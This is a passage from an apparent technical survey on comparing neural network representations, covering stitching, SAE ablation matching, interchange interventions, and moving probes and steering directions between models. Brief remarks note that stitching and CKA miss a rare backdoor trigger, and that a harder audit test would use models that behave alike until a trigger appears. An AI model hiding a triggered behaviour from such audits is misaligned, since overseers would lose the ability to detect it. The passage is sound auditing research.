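Usable information includes only what predictors in V can extract from a layer, which may be less than the layer contains. The stitching gap is the lowest loss any allowed connector can reach minus the receiver's own loss, or zero if that difference is negative. Almudévar and Ortega prove that this gap equals the usable information about Y that the receiver's layer would add to the sender's.

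The gap therefore depends on what information the layers carry about the label, regardless of which cue it comes from. Identifying one of ten equally common digits takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits. If every digit has its own colour, colour and shape each supply all 3.3 bits, so neither adds anything to the other and the gap is zero. If the colours are random, colour supplies 0 bits, and a stitched network that receives only colour can do no better than guess. Testing on inputs where the two cues disagree would therefore reveal the difference, but researchers have to know which cues to separate.

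### Capacity, task and controls

A stitching result also depends on the connector's *capacity*, the range of maps it can implement. With no connector, even two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons would fail to fit. At the other extreme, Bansal and colleagues found that retraining all of the receiver's later layers instead of adding a connector could fail to distinguish a trained sender from a random one. Between these extremes, capacity may have little effect, since the error hardly changed when they tried connectors that combined activations from areas between 1 × 1 and 9 × 9 positions.

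Almudévar and Ortega prove that enlarging the set of allowed maps can never reduce how well one layer can reconstruct another. In their experiments, rotations reconstructed the least, rotations with rescaling more, and unrestricted linear maps the most. Two layers can therefore look different with one connector and nearly identical with another. But the proof covers only the reconstruction of activations. A stitched network's accuracy on new inputs can still fall if a larger connector overfits. Even a linear connector between two layers with 512 channels each has more than 260,000 weights.

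Researchers can also limit how many dimensions pass through the connector. When Csiszárik and colleagues did this, they found that the directions with the most variance were not always the most informative. This is another reason not to rely on scores that emphasize high-variance directions, such as CKA.

The choice of task matters because an easy task requires little information. For example, the connector needs to transmit only one bit to tell animals from vehicles. Almudévar and Ortega prove that if two layers are equivalent for a detailed task, they are also equivalent for any coarser version of it, as long as the allowed predictors can merge categories. They tested this on CIFAR-100, whose 100 categories form 20 larger groups. With the same networks, stitching scores were almost always higher for the groups than for the categories. The most demanding task is to reconstruct the input,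 and two layers equivalent for that task are equivalent for every task whose answer the input determines.

The usual *control* is a sender with random weights. If it stitches well, either the connector must be doing much of the computation or the receiver needs little more than the input. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests using this result to measure how much unwanted learning the connector does. In Bansal and colleagues' tests, random senders had high penalties at late layers but low ones at early layers, so a successful stitch between early layers is weak evidence that the two networks learned the same thing in training.

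Comparing against a random sender doesn't rule out the failures that Smith and colleagues found. A random network does not cluster images by category, so it stitches badly at late layers, and a colour network easily beats it. Clustered noise is a harder control. If noise with one cluster per category stitches as well as the trained sender, a sender only needs to separate the categories to produce the result.

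Stitching a network to itself is also useful because it shows what the connector adds. Smith and colleagues found that self-stitching could raise a network's accuracy. They also found that layers from the colour network improved the shape network and, at some layers, the reverse was true. Two networks can't each have a better representation than the other, so Bansal and colleagues were wrong to assume that a negative penalty proves the sender's representation is better.

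### Three repairs

One fix is to return to *direct matching*, which keeps the connector's output close to the receiver's normal activations. Balogh and Jelasity tested it with Ding and colleagues' method, which compares each score with differences in probe accuracy. Across 12 combinations of test, dataset and architecture, the accuracy of directly matched connectors had rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.98 with those differences. CKA's correlations ranged from 0.63 to 0.99, and Procrustes had no significant correlation in one case.

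But direct matching can be too strict, since it penalizes differences in activity that don't affect the receiver's later layers. It also doesn't rule out that the two networks use different cues. If colour and shape always agree, a linear map can send each colour's cluster to the receiver's average activation for the corresponding digit.

Almudévar and Ortega address this by stitching in both directions. They divide the stitched network's accuracy by the receiver's, do the same with the roles reversed, and take the lower ratio. Stitching in only one direction can make two layers look equivalent when they hold different information. For example, a layer that records a bird's exact species can replace one that records only whether the bird is a songbird, but not the reverse. In 12,459 comparisons between layers of image classifiers, the two directions often gave similar results, but many pairs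 differed considerably.

Stitching in both directions gives a precise definition of functional similarity, in which each layer can replace the other without loss for a given task and set of connectors. But a layer that encodes colour and one that encodes shape can also meet this definition, as the swapped stitches of Smith and colleagues indicate. When the two cues always agree, they carry the same information about the label, so stitching in the second direction adds no protection against mistaking one for the other.

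The third repair does address different cues. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* tests whether the receiver also *treats alike* the inputs that the sender treats alike. It works as follows:

1. For each training image x, start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the sender's activations at the chosen layer are almost the same as for x. Call the result x′.
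2. Run the receiver on x′ and record its output, or its activations at one or more layers.
3. Train the connector on the x′ images, with the receiver's recorded responses as targets.
4. Test the stitched network on ordinary images.

If the sender encodes only colour, x and x′ may have the same colour but different shapes. A receiver that encodes shape will respond differently to them, so the connector learns from targets that do not fit ordinary images, and the stitched network does badly on the test. The method does not have this effect if the targets are the true labels, because training then does not use the receiver's response to x′.

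The study stitched four senders into one CIFAR-10 classifier, the receiver, and measured how closely the stitched network's predictions agreed with the receiver's. The senders were the receiver itself, a copy with a different seed, a network first trained without labels, and a network that relied on coloured pixels added to each image as a clue to its category. Ordinary stitching gave high agreement at late layers for all four, even with direct matching. With the repair, agreement fell more sharply the more the sender's training differed from the receiver's, and it quickly dropped to chance for the network that relied on added pixels. The main results also held for other architectures, including vision transformers.

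The repair also largely stopped connectors from using clues that neither network had learned. When the researchers added telltale pixels only to the images used for stitching, ordinary connectors used them, whichever training targets they were given. Repaired connectors mostly did not, although some in transformers still did when the targets were the receiver's final outputs.

A low score on this test is harder to interpret than a high one. The x′ images can look like noise, and two networks may respond to such images differently even if they use the same cues on photographs. In the study, networks trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to images agreed with each other more than ordinary networks did. Low agreement between ordinary networks may therefore partly reflect their erratic responses to unnatural images. The method would also need changes for language models, because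 words cannot be adjusted gradually as pixels can.

### What a successful stitch establishes

A successful stitch with a task-trained connector shows that the sender's layer contains enough information for the task, on the kind of data tested, in a form the connector can pass on to the receiver. The two networks therefore carry the same information only in a limited sense, covering what the task requires and only in the direction from sender to receiver. This is enough for an engineer building a working network from parts, but it does not show that the networks have matching units or rely on the same properties of the input. Success with direct matching is stronger evidence, because the connector also reproduces the receiver's usual activity.

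A failed stitch is ambiguous evidence that two layers differ. Balogh and Jelasity argue that a failure after task training can still be evidence that the layers are not similar, because training could have succeeded without matching their representations. Smith and colleagues reply that training may have missed a good connector. Csiszárik and colleagues got the most stable results by starting task training from the least-squares solution, so a failure that recurs over several training runs from that starting point deserves more weight.

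Like CKA, stitching is poor at detecting rare features. If the sender does not represent the backdoor trigger from the earlier example, which occurs in 1 of every 10,000 inputs, the stitched network's error rises by at most 0.01 percentage points. Testing only on inputs with the trigger would reveal the increase. But even if the stitched network then behaved exactly like the receiver, the connector might be relying on something else those inputs share, such as their length or topic.

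## Testing a match by removing or adding the feature

Stitching tests whole layers, and a connector can succeed by relying on properties of the input that the receiver does not use. To find out whether two units do the same thing, researchers can change the activity of each one and compare the effects on the output. The simplest change is ablation, which removes a unit's contribution and runs the rest of the network without it.

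### Same activity, different effects

Suppose two language models each have a latent for French text, and the two latents are equally active on every token. In the first model, later layers use the latent to choose French words. In the second, later layers get the language from elsewhere, without using the latent. The correlation between the latents is 1, but removing the first makes its model start writing in English, while removing the second changes nothing. In a model trained to answer every question in English, a latent with the same activity might suppress French words.

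An ablation test can tell these cases apart if researchers can compare the two changes in output. The comparison is easy for two SAEs on the same layer of one network, because the effects of both ablations pass through the same later layers. It is harder for two language models with different vocabularies.

### Ablating matched latents in image models

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* applies the test to SAEs on two image models, DINOv2 (trained on images alone) and SigLIP (trained on images paired with text). Both models turn an image into a set of vectors, most of which represent small patches of the image. The study always compared two SAEs on the same layer of the same model, so its results are about whether SAE seeds share features, not whether DINOv2 and SigLIP do.

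There were three settings, each with five SAEs that differed only in seed. The study sampled 128 latents from each SAE and used the Hungarian method on decoder directions to find their partners in the other four, which gave 2,560 matched pairs per setting. It then removed each latent and its partner separately and compared the effects on 500 images that had played no part in training the SAEs. If p is the change in the model's output from removing the first latent and q the change from removing its partner, the *output error* is

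Σ‖q − p‖² / Σ‖p‖²

where the sums run over all the images. The error is 0 if the two changes are identical, 1 if removing the partner does nothing, and 2 if the changes are equally large but perpendicular. A pair passes if its error is at most 0.25, a bound the study fixed before measuring the three settings.

| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents per SAE | 6,144 | 6,144 | 3,072 |
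| Active latents per vector, on average | 552 | 223 | 76 |
| Matched pairs that pass, of 2,560 | 304 (12%) | 1,057 (41%) | 1,790 (70%) |
| Strong matches | 512 | 1,338 | 2,016 |
| Strong matches that fail | 208 | 281 | 226 |

A strong match is a pair whose decoder directions and encoder weights both have cosines above 0.7, much like the rule Paulo and Belrose used to get their 30%. No weaker match passed in any of the three settings, but many strong matches had different effects, including 41% of those in layer 6 of DINOv2.

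The low pass rate in that layer has at least two possible causes. The effect of an ablation there passes through six later layers instead of one, and the SAEs have many more active latents. Most of the shortfall arises before the later layers have any effect, because only a fifth of the pairs were strong matches to begin with.

Chance and general properties of SAEs do not explain the passes. When the second SAE had random decoder directions, none of the 3,200 pairs in each setting passed. SAEs trained on artificial activations were tested in two settings, and one of 5,120 pairs passed. In another control, added after the main results were known, partners were shuffled among trained latents, and none of the 4,608 shuffled pairs passed.

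Matching decoder directions are not enough to show that two latents share a feature. The study also made copies of each SAE that kept every decoder direction but swapped the latents' activation rules. Each latent and its partner in the copy had a decoder cosine of exactly 1, but none of the 640 pairs passed.

Feature splitting could explain some failures. To test this, the study replaced the single partner with up to eight latents, chosen so that their combined contribution came as close as possible to the original's. This added at most five passes in any setting, while a weighted sum fitted over all the latents of the second SAE added 41 to 62 passes. Splitting that simple sums can undo therefore explains few of the failures.

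### A causal test also has a cut-off

The bound of 0.25 is a choice, like a cosine of 0.7, and the share of passing pairs depends on it:

| Bound on the output error | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.5% | 33.7% | 61.1% |
| 0.25 | 11.9% | 41.3% | 69.9% |
| 0.5 | 16.3% | 46.3% | 74.9% |

The settings stay in the same order, but the share in layer 6 more than doubles from the strictest bound to the loosest. This change is still much smaller than the one the cosine cut-off caused in Ghosh and colleagues' most extreme case.

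The bound also has a clearer meaning than a decoder cosine. If s is the causal similarity of the pair, as defined at the start, and R is the size of the second effect divided by the size of the first, the output error equals

1 + R² − 2Rs

For a given s, this has a minimum of 1 − s², reached when R equals s. A pair can therefore pass a bound of 0.25 only if its causal similarity is at least √0.75, or about 0.87. The minimum similarity is 0.95 for a bound of 0.1 and 0.71 for a bound of 0.5.

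Unlike causal similarity, the output error depends on which latent comes first. If the second effect has the same direction as the first but half the size, the error is 0.25 and the pair just passes. In the reverse order, the second effect is twice the size of the first, so the error is 1 and the pair fails. A test of whether two latents are interchangeable should therefore include both orders.

### Predicting the result from the layer itself

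Running the later layers for every ablation is slow, so it would help to predict the outcome from the layer where the latents are. On a given input, the first latent contributes f(x)u to the layer and the second contributes g(x)v, where u and v have length 1. The squared distance between these contributions is f² + g² − 2fg(u · v). Summing over all inputs and dividing by the sum of f² gives the *layer error*,

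1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the activation similarity, and r is the overall size of the second latent's activations divided by that of the first. It is the same quantity as the output error, measured before the later layers have acted.

For example, suppose c = 0.96, ρ = 0.95 and r = 1. The layer error is 2 − 2 × 0.912, or about 0.18, so we would predict a pass. If the activation similarity were only 0.8, the error would be 0.46. If the similarity stayed at 0.95 but the second latent were 1.5 times as active, the error would be 0.51. Either change would lead us to predict a failure, although neither affects the decoder cosine. If the decoder cosine is only 0.7, the usual cut-off for a match, the layer error is at least 0.51 even when the activations match perfectly, so the two latents' contributions are far from interchangeable.

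*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* compared this prediction with a rule based on weights alone. The weight rule used cut-offs of 0.96 for the decoder cosine and 0.71 for the encoder cosine, which best predicted the ablation results in a separate development setting. Out of 2,560 predictions in each of the three settings, the weight rule got 57, 66 and 86 wrong, while the layer error, with a bound of 0.25, got 34, 23 and 34 wrong. The study added the layer error only after the first results were in, but it then froze both rules and tested them on new latents and new images. In those tests, the layer error was wrong for 32 to 38 pairs and the weight rule for 58 to 63.

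Even a perfect rule would make some errors by this count, because the ablation test's verdict can change with the images used. When the study split the 500 images in half, the two halves gave different verdicts for 28, 41 and 46 pairs. The layer error is therefore about as reliable as repeating the ablation test on other images. It is also faster to compute, taking about a hundredth of a second per pair in layer 6 of DINOv2, compared with 1.08 seconds for the ablation test.

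At least one wrong prediction was not due to the choice of images. In layer 11 of DINOv2, one pair had a layer error of 0.178 but an output error of 0.451, and the disagreement persisted on every set of images, including a third set that was not used to find it. These figures imply that the cosine between the two changes fell from 0.92 at the layer to 0.79 at the output. The later layers amplified the difference between the two contributions.

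### Why a good screen can still fail

The formula for causal similarity from Suvorikova and colleagues explains when such failures are possible. For a small enough ablation, the later layers behave almost like a fixed matrix J, the Jacobian, which gives the change in each output per unit of change in each activation. Removing the two latents then changes the output by −f(x)Ju and −g(x)Jv, so if J is the same for every input,

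causal similarity ≈ activation similarity × cosine(Ju, Jv)

The second factor is at most 1, so causal similarity cannot exceed activation similarity. Low activation similarity is therefore good evidence against a causal match, but high activation similarity is not enough to show that there is one. The layer error in effect replaces the cosine of Ju and Jv with the cosine of u and v. This works well when the later layers roughly preserve angles, which is most plausible when few layers remain.

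In real networks, J depends on the input, so the limit can fail. Suppose two latents are each active on ten inputs, always with the same strength, and only one input activates both. Their activation similarity is 0.1. If the later layers respond to the latents only on that input, and in the same way to both, the causal similarity is 1. For such cases, Suvorikova and colleagues derive a corrected limit that gives more weight to inputs where the output is sensitive to the latents. Computing it requires information about the later layers, so it isn't a quick screen. They did not measure causal similarity in their main experiments, so the evidence that screening works comes mostly from the image models.

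Screening is much riskier between two different networks. The same algebra applies if their outputs are comparable, but each network has its own J, and the decoder cosine is no longer meaningful. Activation similarity is still an upper bound on causal similarity, but no measurement at the layer shows whether the second factor is near 1, 0 or −1.

The layer error is probably good enough for a rough count of how many latents two SAEs of one network share, since a few dozen mistakes in 2,560 hardly change the total. It also helps discard hopeless pairs before a slower test. But an auditor who wants to rely on one particular match needs to run the ablation.

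### Twenty-two recurring latents and one switch

Even within a single model, a latent that is reliably active during a task may contribute little to performing it. Earlier work, which used only English instructions and translations out of English, had identified latents in Gemma 2 that seemed to make the model start translating. In *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 4B, using one existing set of SAEs for each model. They covered four settings: English to Chinese with English instructions, Chinese to English with Chinese instructions, and Chinese to Japanese with instructions in either language.

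In each setting, they looked for latents that were strongly and frequently active at key points of the prompt, such as the name of the target language. They then kept only the candidates whose removal shifted the model's internal activations in a consistent direction. In each model, 22 latents met these conditions in all four settings, though the equal counts are a coincidence. The latents recurred across settings within one model, so this is not evidence that Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 share features.

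The researchers next removed or doubled each latent's activation at the end of the prompt, on 862 new examples, and scored the translations with COMET, a learned measure of quality. A latent that starts translation should lower the score when removed and raise it when doubled. They concluded that only one latent per model clearly did both:

| | Doubled | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, layer 10, latent 5717 | +2.3 to +5.2 | −0.5 to −5.9 |
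| Gemma 3, layer 20, latent 2456 | +0.6 to +2.2 | −3.3 to −4.2 |

The Gemma 2 latent had the expected effects in all 23 combinations of languages that Nguyen and colleagues tried, and the Gemma 3 latent in 22. The latent seems to control whether the model translates at all. When translating from English to Chinese, 36% of Gemma 2's outputs were not translations into Chinese. Doubling the latent reduced this share to 22%, and removing the latent raised it to 53%. Doubling the latent had little effect on summarizing texts or finding names in them.

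The contrast between 22 and 1 is less sharp in Gemma 3 than in Gemma 2, because six of the other 21 latents in Gemma 3 also had effects with the expected signs in all four settings, though these effects were smaller. For example, doubling latent 11066 in layer 18 raised the score by 0.6 to 1.0, and removing it lowered the score by 0.5 to 2.0. The number of latents that count as causal depends on the effect size required, and the study set no formal minimum.

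The results show that neither recurrence nor a consistent internal shift identifies what a latent does. The selection had already used ablation, but it measured the direction of the change inside the model, not the effect on the translation. The results also do not show that the other latents play different roles in different languages, since those latents might have no effect in any setting.

### One set of latents in four language models

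Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, tested effects across different networks. They trained one SAE on four language models at once: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. The SAE has a separate encoder and decoder for each model but a single set of 32,768 latents, so no matching is needed afterwards. When each model's active latents were selected separately, the median correlation of a latent's activations between models was 0.79, compared with 0.43 for the best matches between separately trained SAEs. Training partly rewards this agreement, because each model's activations must help reconstruct the others'.

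Comparing effects on the output is a more independent test of a match, because nothing in training rewards similar effects. Ognev and colleagues took 280 latents and *injected* each one into each model, adding the model's own decoder direction for that latent at four times its typical strong activation. They recorded the 30 tokens whose scores rose most and compared the lists between models as text, which avoids the problem of different vocabularies. The median overlap was 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.00 for mismatched latents.

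So the effects are related, but far from identical. The figure is a lower bound on their similarity, because models can express the same idea with different tokens. For instance, a latent for rock layers promoted "sedimentary" and "stratigraphic" in Gemma-3 and the Chinese equivalents in Qwen3. But some latents for word fragments promoted incoherent lists of tokens in every model, which can't be explained by differences in language.

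The latents' descriptions matched across models much better than their effects did. For 90 of the latents, the researchers wrote a separate description from each model's most strongly activating texts, and in 88 cases all four described the same concept. In another test, scores for how clearly a description identified a latent's activity correlated at about 0.9 between models. Scores for whether changing the latent produced the described behaviour correlated at only 0.37 to 0.46, so Ognev and colleagues call the functional alignment "partial". A description written for one model is therefore a good guide to when the latent will be active in another, but is less reliable for predicting the effect of changing it.

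### Backups, doses and unnatural activations

Ablation can miss a shared feature if a network has a *backup*, like the two interchangeable nodes in the earlier example. Later components can also compensate for a missing one. Suppose two networks use a feature in the same way, but a backup in the second reduces the effect of removal to an eighth of its size in the first. The output error is then 0.77, so the pair fails, but the causal similarity is still 1, since that score ignores size. Reporting both scores distinguishes a weaker effect from a different one. If the backup hides the effect completely, neither score can reveal the match, and researchers have to remove several units together. Nguyen and colleagues tested their latents only one at a time, so some of the 21 without the expected effect may have one when removed together. Backups are less of a problem when comparing two SAEs of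 one network, because the same backups affect both ablations.

Adding a feature can reveal an effect that a backup hides, but the experimenter must choose how much to add (the dose). Ablation avoids this choice because it removes exactly what the unit contributed. Nguyen and colleagues found that the effect of their translation latents usually peaked at two to three times the normal activation and then levelled off or reversed. Ognev and colleagues added 12 of their latents while the models were writing and had language models judge the texts. At the latent's typical strong activation, the share of texts about the intended concept rose by 16 to 22 percentage points with little loss of coherence. At twice that dose, it rose by 30 to 42 points, but the writing got visibly worse. At four times the dose, fluency collapsed. Comparing two networks at a single dose can therefore be misleading if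 one degrades at a lower dose than the other.

Some units have no effect however strongly they are added. Latents that detect month names or the years in citations, for example, never made the models write about these things. A unit that recognizes a word need not help the model produce it, so two such latents may match perfectly and still fail a test that adds them.

Both kinds of intervention can also create *unnatural activations*, combinations of activations that never occur when the network processes real inputs. Removing a latent for fur while leaving the one for dogs in place may put a layer in a state that no photograph produces, and later layers may respond erratically. This may have happened with latent 273 in layer 12 of Gemma 3. Removing it lowered translation quality by 10 to 20 points, but doubling it also lowered quality, by 1 to 6 points. Translation may depend on this latent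 being at its normal level, or both changes may simply disrupt later layers. If ablating either of two units causes this kind of disruption, the ablations could have similar effects even if the units share no feature.

Adding an unrelated latent at the same strength is a useful control. When Ognev and colleagues did this, the share of texts about the intended concept stayed within 4 percentage points of normal at every dose, so disruption alone does not explain their results. Researchers can also avoid extreme values by replacing a unit's activity with its activity on another real input, but the network may never have produced that value in combination with the rest of the layer's activity.

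## Moving activity and directions from one network into another

An *interchange intervention* replaces part of a network's activity on one input with its activity on another real input, then checks whether the output changes as a hypothesis about that part predicts. Removing a unit can show that the output depends on it, but swapping its activity also tests what its different values mean, because the hypothesis has to predict a specific output for every pair of inputs. The replacement can also come from a second network, which directly tests whether the two networks represent something in the same way. This requires a map between their activation spaces, and a map trained to make the swap work may succeed even if their representations differ.

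### Swapping a variable within one network

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the method with a tiny network that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. It has two neurons,

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. Suppose we think that h₁ stores the first input and h₂ the second. To test this, we run the network on a *base* input (0, 1) and a *source* input (1, 1), then replace h₁ in the base run with its value from the source run. If we are right, the network should now behave as if both inputs were 1. But h₁ is 0.60 on the source input and h₂ is 0.94 on the base input, so the sum is only 1.54 and the output stays "false".

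The network does store the two inputs separately, but along directions that don't line up with individual neurons. Rotating the pair (h₁, h₂) by 20 degrees recovers x₁ and x₂ exactly. If we swap the first rotated coordinate and then rotate back, the sum is 1.88 and the output changes to "true", as predicted.

*Distributed Alignment Search* (DAS) finds such rotations by training. Researchers propose an algorithm that might explain the network and assign some of a layer's rotated coordinates to each variable in the algorithm. They freeze the network and adjust the rotation until swapping those coordinates has the same effect on the output as changing the variable has in the algorithm. The score is *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

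Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a network that receives two pairs of objects and classifies whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither, as opposed to only one. The natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. In a layer of 16 neurons, DAS found a rotation with 100% accuracy for this algorithm. The best alignments with unrotated neurons reached 60–73%, compared with 50% for guessing.

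Even a perfect score may not show which feature the swap moved. The researchers also fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word. DAS found coordinates that seemed to represent whether one word implies the other, as "dog" implies "mammal", again with 100% accuracy. But a second rotation split these coordinates into one part for each word, and swapping the parts separately worked 97–98% of the time, so BERT had stored the two words rather than the relation between them. The same kind of split failed in the equality network, so that network did represent equality. Two networks could therefore pass the same DAS test for a relation when only one of them represents it.

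### Swapping between two networks

Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, extends DAS to pairs of networks. Each network gets its own rotation, with a scale factor, and the same number of rotated coordinates in both form a shared subspace. A swap between them works as follows:

1. Run the source network on one input and the receiving network on another, and rotate the activations of each.
2. Replace the receiving network's shared coordinates with those of the source network, and leave its other coordinates as they are.
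3. Undo the receiving network's rotation and run its remaining layers.
4. Check whether it now behaves as it should with the source's information.

If Q₁ and Q₂ are the two rotations, and D is a matrix that keeps the shared coordinates and sets the others to zero, moving activity h₂ from network 2 into activity h₁ in network 1 gives

h₁′ = Q₁⁻¹ [(I − D) Q₁h₁ + D Q₂h₂]

when the layers are equally wide. Training uses swaps from network 1 to network 2, from network 2 to network 1, and within each network. Grant reports the accuracy in the worst of these four directions, so a pair scores well only if each network can use the other's activity as well as its own. The swaps within each network also encourage the rotations to keep activity that does not affect behaviour out of the shared subspace.

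Grant tested the method on small networks trained to count. Each sequence showed 1 to 20 objects, and the network then had to produce the same number of response tokens. Swapping worked between GRUs (a type of recurrent network) that differed only in seed. It failed between the hidden states of a GRU and a small transformer, although the states scored as similar on CKA and RSA. The GRU keeps a running count in a vector that it carries from one token to the next, whereas the transformer counts the earlier tokens again at every step. Replacing the transformer's activity at one position therefore doesn't change the count it uses later.

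The failed swap does not prove that the transformer does not represent the count. It may well represent the count at each position, which would explain the high CKA, but it does not rely on that count to continue. Grant also describes a stepwise version that swaps activity at every position up to a chosen point, which suits networks that recompute information this way.

Swapping is also stricter than stitching. Between GRUs, stitching worked almost perfectly with a connector that passed on only 2 dimensions, while swapping needed a shared subspace of about 4. A connector can draw on any of the sender's activity, including activity the sender never uses. It also replaces the receiver's whole vector, so one suitable vector for each behaviour is enough, as in the earlier stitching examples. A swap replaces only part of the receiver's activity, and the new part has to work with the rest. The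 comparison may exaggerate the difference because it uses the worst direction for swaps and only the trained direction for stitching, but DAS within a single GRU also needed about 4 dimensions.

Researchers can also restrict the swap to one variable. Grant trained another GRU to work through sums such as 3 + 4 = 7 and 7 + 11 = 18, after a token giving the number of operations. This network tracks the running total and the number of operations left. Grant could swap the count in a counting GRU with the number of operations left, but swaps with the running total were less accurate, even when both were limited to the numbers from 1 to 10. So two networks may share a representation of number for one use of numbers but not for another.

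### Telling toxic and non-toxic models apart

To try the method on language models, Grant fine-tuned copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on either toxic or non-toxic text, with three seeds for each. After a swap, the receiving model had to predict the words the source model had written. Toxic models did this better with each other than with non-toxic models, so an auditor might compare a new model with one known to be toxic.

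A known non-toxic model would be much less useful as a reference. Non-toxic models were not significantly more compatible with each other than with toxic ones, so the score would be about the same whether or not the new model was toxic. The copies also all came from the same original model, which makes them much easier to align than models from different developers.

The test does not isolate a toxicity feature either, because the shared subspace could carry anything that helps predict the next words. Toxic models might score higher with each other just because their text is more predictable. Grant presents the experiment as a proof of principle. Reading these models' output would also have revealed the toxicity, so a harder test would use models that behave alike until a rare trigger appears.

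### Why probes and steering directions need different rules

Researchers often want to move a direction rather than the activity on a particular input. They use a probe to read a concept from activations, and they add a steering direction to activations to change behaviour. A direction that serves both purposes in one model can need a different counterpart for each purpose in another.

Suppose models A and B both have two-dimensional activations, and B's follow from A's by

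b₁ = a₁ + a₂ and b₂ = a₂

The reverse map is then a₁ = b₁ − b₂ and a₂ = b₂. As matrices, with a semicolon between rows, the forward map is M = [1 1; 0 1] and the reverse map is N = [1 −1; 0 1].

Let a₁ be the strength of the concept. In A, the direction (1, 0) both reads a₁ and raises it. To find the steering direction for B, we ask how B's activations move when a₁ rises by 1. The answer is that b₁ rises by 1 and b₂ stays the same, so the direction is (1, 0). To find the probe for B, we ask how to calculate a₁ from B's activations. The answer is b₁ − b₂, so the probe is (1, −1). In general, for a steering direction δ and a probe w in A,

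steering direction in B = Mδ

probe in B = Nᵀw

where Nᵀ is the transpose of N, here [1 0; −1 1]. Using the wrong rule does harm in both cases. Carried forward by M, the probe would read b₁, which is a₁ + a₂, and so mix in something unrelated. Steering B along (1, −1) would correspond to raising a₁ by 2 and lowering a₂ by 1.

If the map is a rotation, the transpose of the reverse map equals the forward map, so the two rules give the same result. Alpman and Altun used a rotation to move their probes between models, so they did not have to choose between the rules.

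An SAE latent needs both rules, because its encoder reads activations and its decoder adds a direction to them. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models with Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) trained a forward and a reverse map together so that each would undo the other. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) report in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that Chen and colleagues used these maps to transfer SAEs, probes and steering directions between models of different sizes from the same family. But Chen and colleagues tested probes and steering directions on different pairs of models, so their results cannot show which of the two transfers better.

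### How much survives the move

Sadeghi and Becker made that comparison on three models from different families, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fitted linear maps in both directions between each pair of models, using 12,800 neutral texts without concept labels. For steering, they used the *mean difference*, which is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. For probing, they adjusted this difference to give less weight to directions that vary a lot among texts of the same kind.

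The best direction for a probe may be a poor one for steering. Suppose the average activity for two kinds of text differs by 1 in each of two independent coordinates, but the second coordinate has nine times the variance among texts of the same kind. The best probe gives the second coordinate only a ninth of the weight of the first. Steering along that probe would hardly move the second coordinate, even if later layers depend on it just as much. Within each model, a direction close to the best probe for truthfulness steered only 21–64% as strongly as the mean difference when both were applied at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral text equally.

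They then moved each kind of direction with a separate rule and compared it with the target model's own direction. For probes, they measured what fraction of the target probe's above-chance AUROC the moved probe retained. For steering, they measured what fraction of the target direction's effect on the model's output the moved direction reproduced.

| Concept | Kept by the probe | Kept by the steering direction |
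|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 81–91% | 44–69% |
| Sentiment | 86–91% | 65–93% |

Each row covers six cases, since each of the three models can send to the other two. The steering direction kept less than the probe in 11 of the 12 cases. Before the experiment, Sadeghi and Becker had decided to count 80% or more as strong sharing and less than 50% as weak sharing. By this rule, nine cases were inconclusive, mostly because steering fell between 50% and 80%. One case showed strong sharing for the probe and weak sharing for steering, and two showed strong sharing for both. The researchers therefore call the difference a tendency.

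Part of the gap arises because AUROC cannot exceed 1, so a probe with an AUROC near 1 can lose much of its separation between the classes without losing much AUROC. For example, a probe with an AUROC of 0.97 that loses a third of its separation, measured in standard deviations, still has an AUROC of about 0.90 and keeps 84% of its advantage over chance. The transferred probes kept only 65–79% of their separation, which was still more than steering kept in 9 of the 12 cases.

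The maps could also account for some of the loss in steering. They explained 48–70% of the variation in the target's activations on new neutral text, but only 13–47% on the texts used to test the concepts. The 12 cases all draw on the same three models, so a peculiarity of one model affects many of them. Gemma's own mean difference, for example, steers well but is almost useless as a probe, with an AUROC of only 0.60 for truthfulness.

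The choice of rule mattered. When the researchers moved probes into Gemma by the steering rule, the probes lost almost all of their advantage over chance. When they moved steering directions by the probe rule, the effect was smaller in all 12 cases. Gemma's mean differences had almost no effect in Llama or Qwen when moved by the probe rule, but had 62–81% of the usual effect when moved by the steering rule.

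A transferred direction can also steer the target network without resembling that network's own direction. Sentiment directions transferred to Gemma from the other two models had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's mean difference, yet steered about 70% as strongly as the mean difference did. Sadeghi and Becker explain that most of Gemma's mean difference lies along directions unrelated to sentiment.

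### Directions that work only during the swap

Successful steering or swapping does not prove that a network normally uses the direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how a swap can work through a path that is otherwise inactive. In their smallest example, a network turns a number x into three activations and then back into x:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 2h₂ + h₃

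Only h₃ carries x to the output. The activation h₁ varies with x but is *disconnected*, meaning that it has no effect on the output. The activation h₂ is *dormant*, meaning that it could change the output but is 0 on every input.

The direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ is (1, 1, 0)/√2. Swapping activity along it from the input 5 into the input 1 changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 5, as if the direction stored x. The disconnected h₁ differs between the inputs, and the swap carries part of that difference into the dormant h₂, which changes the output.

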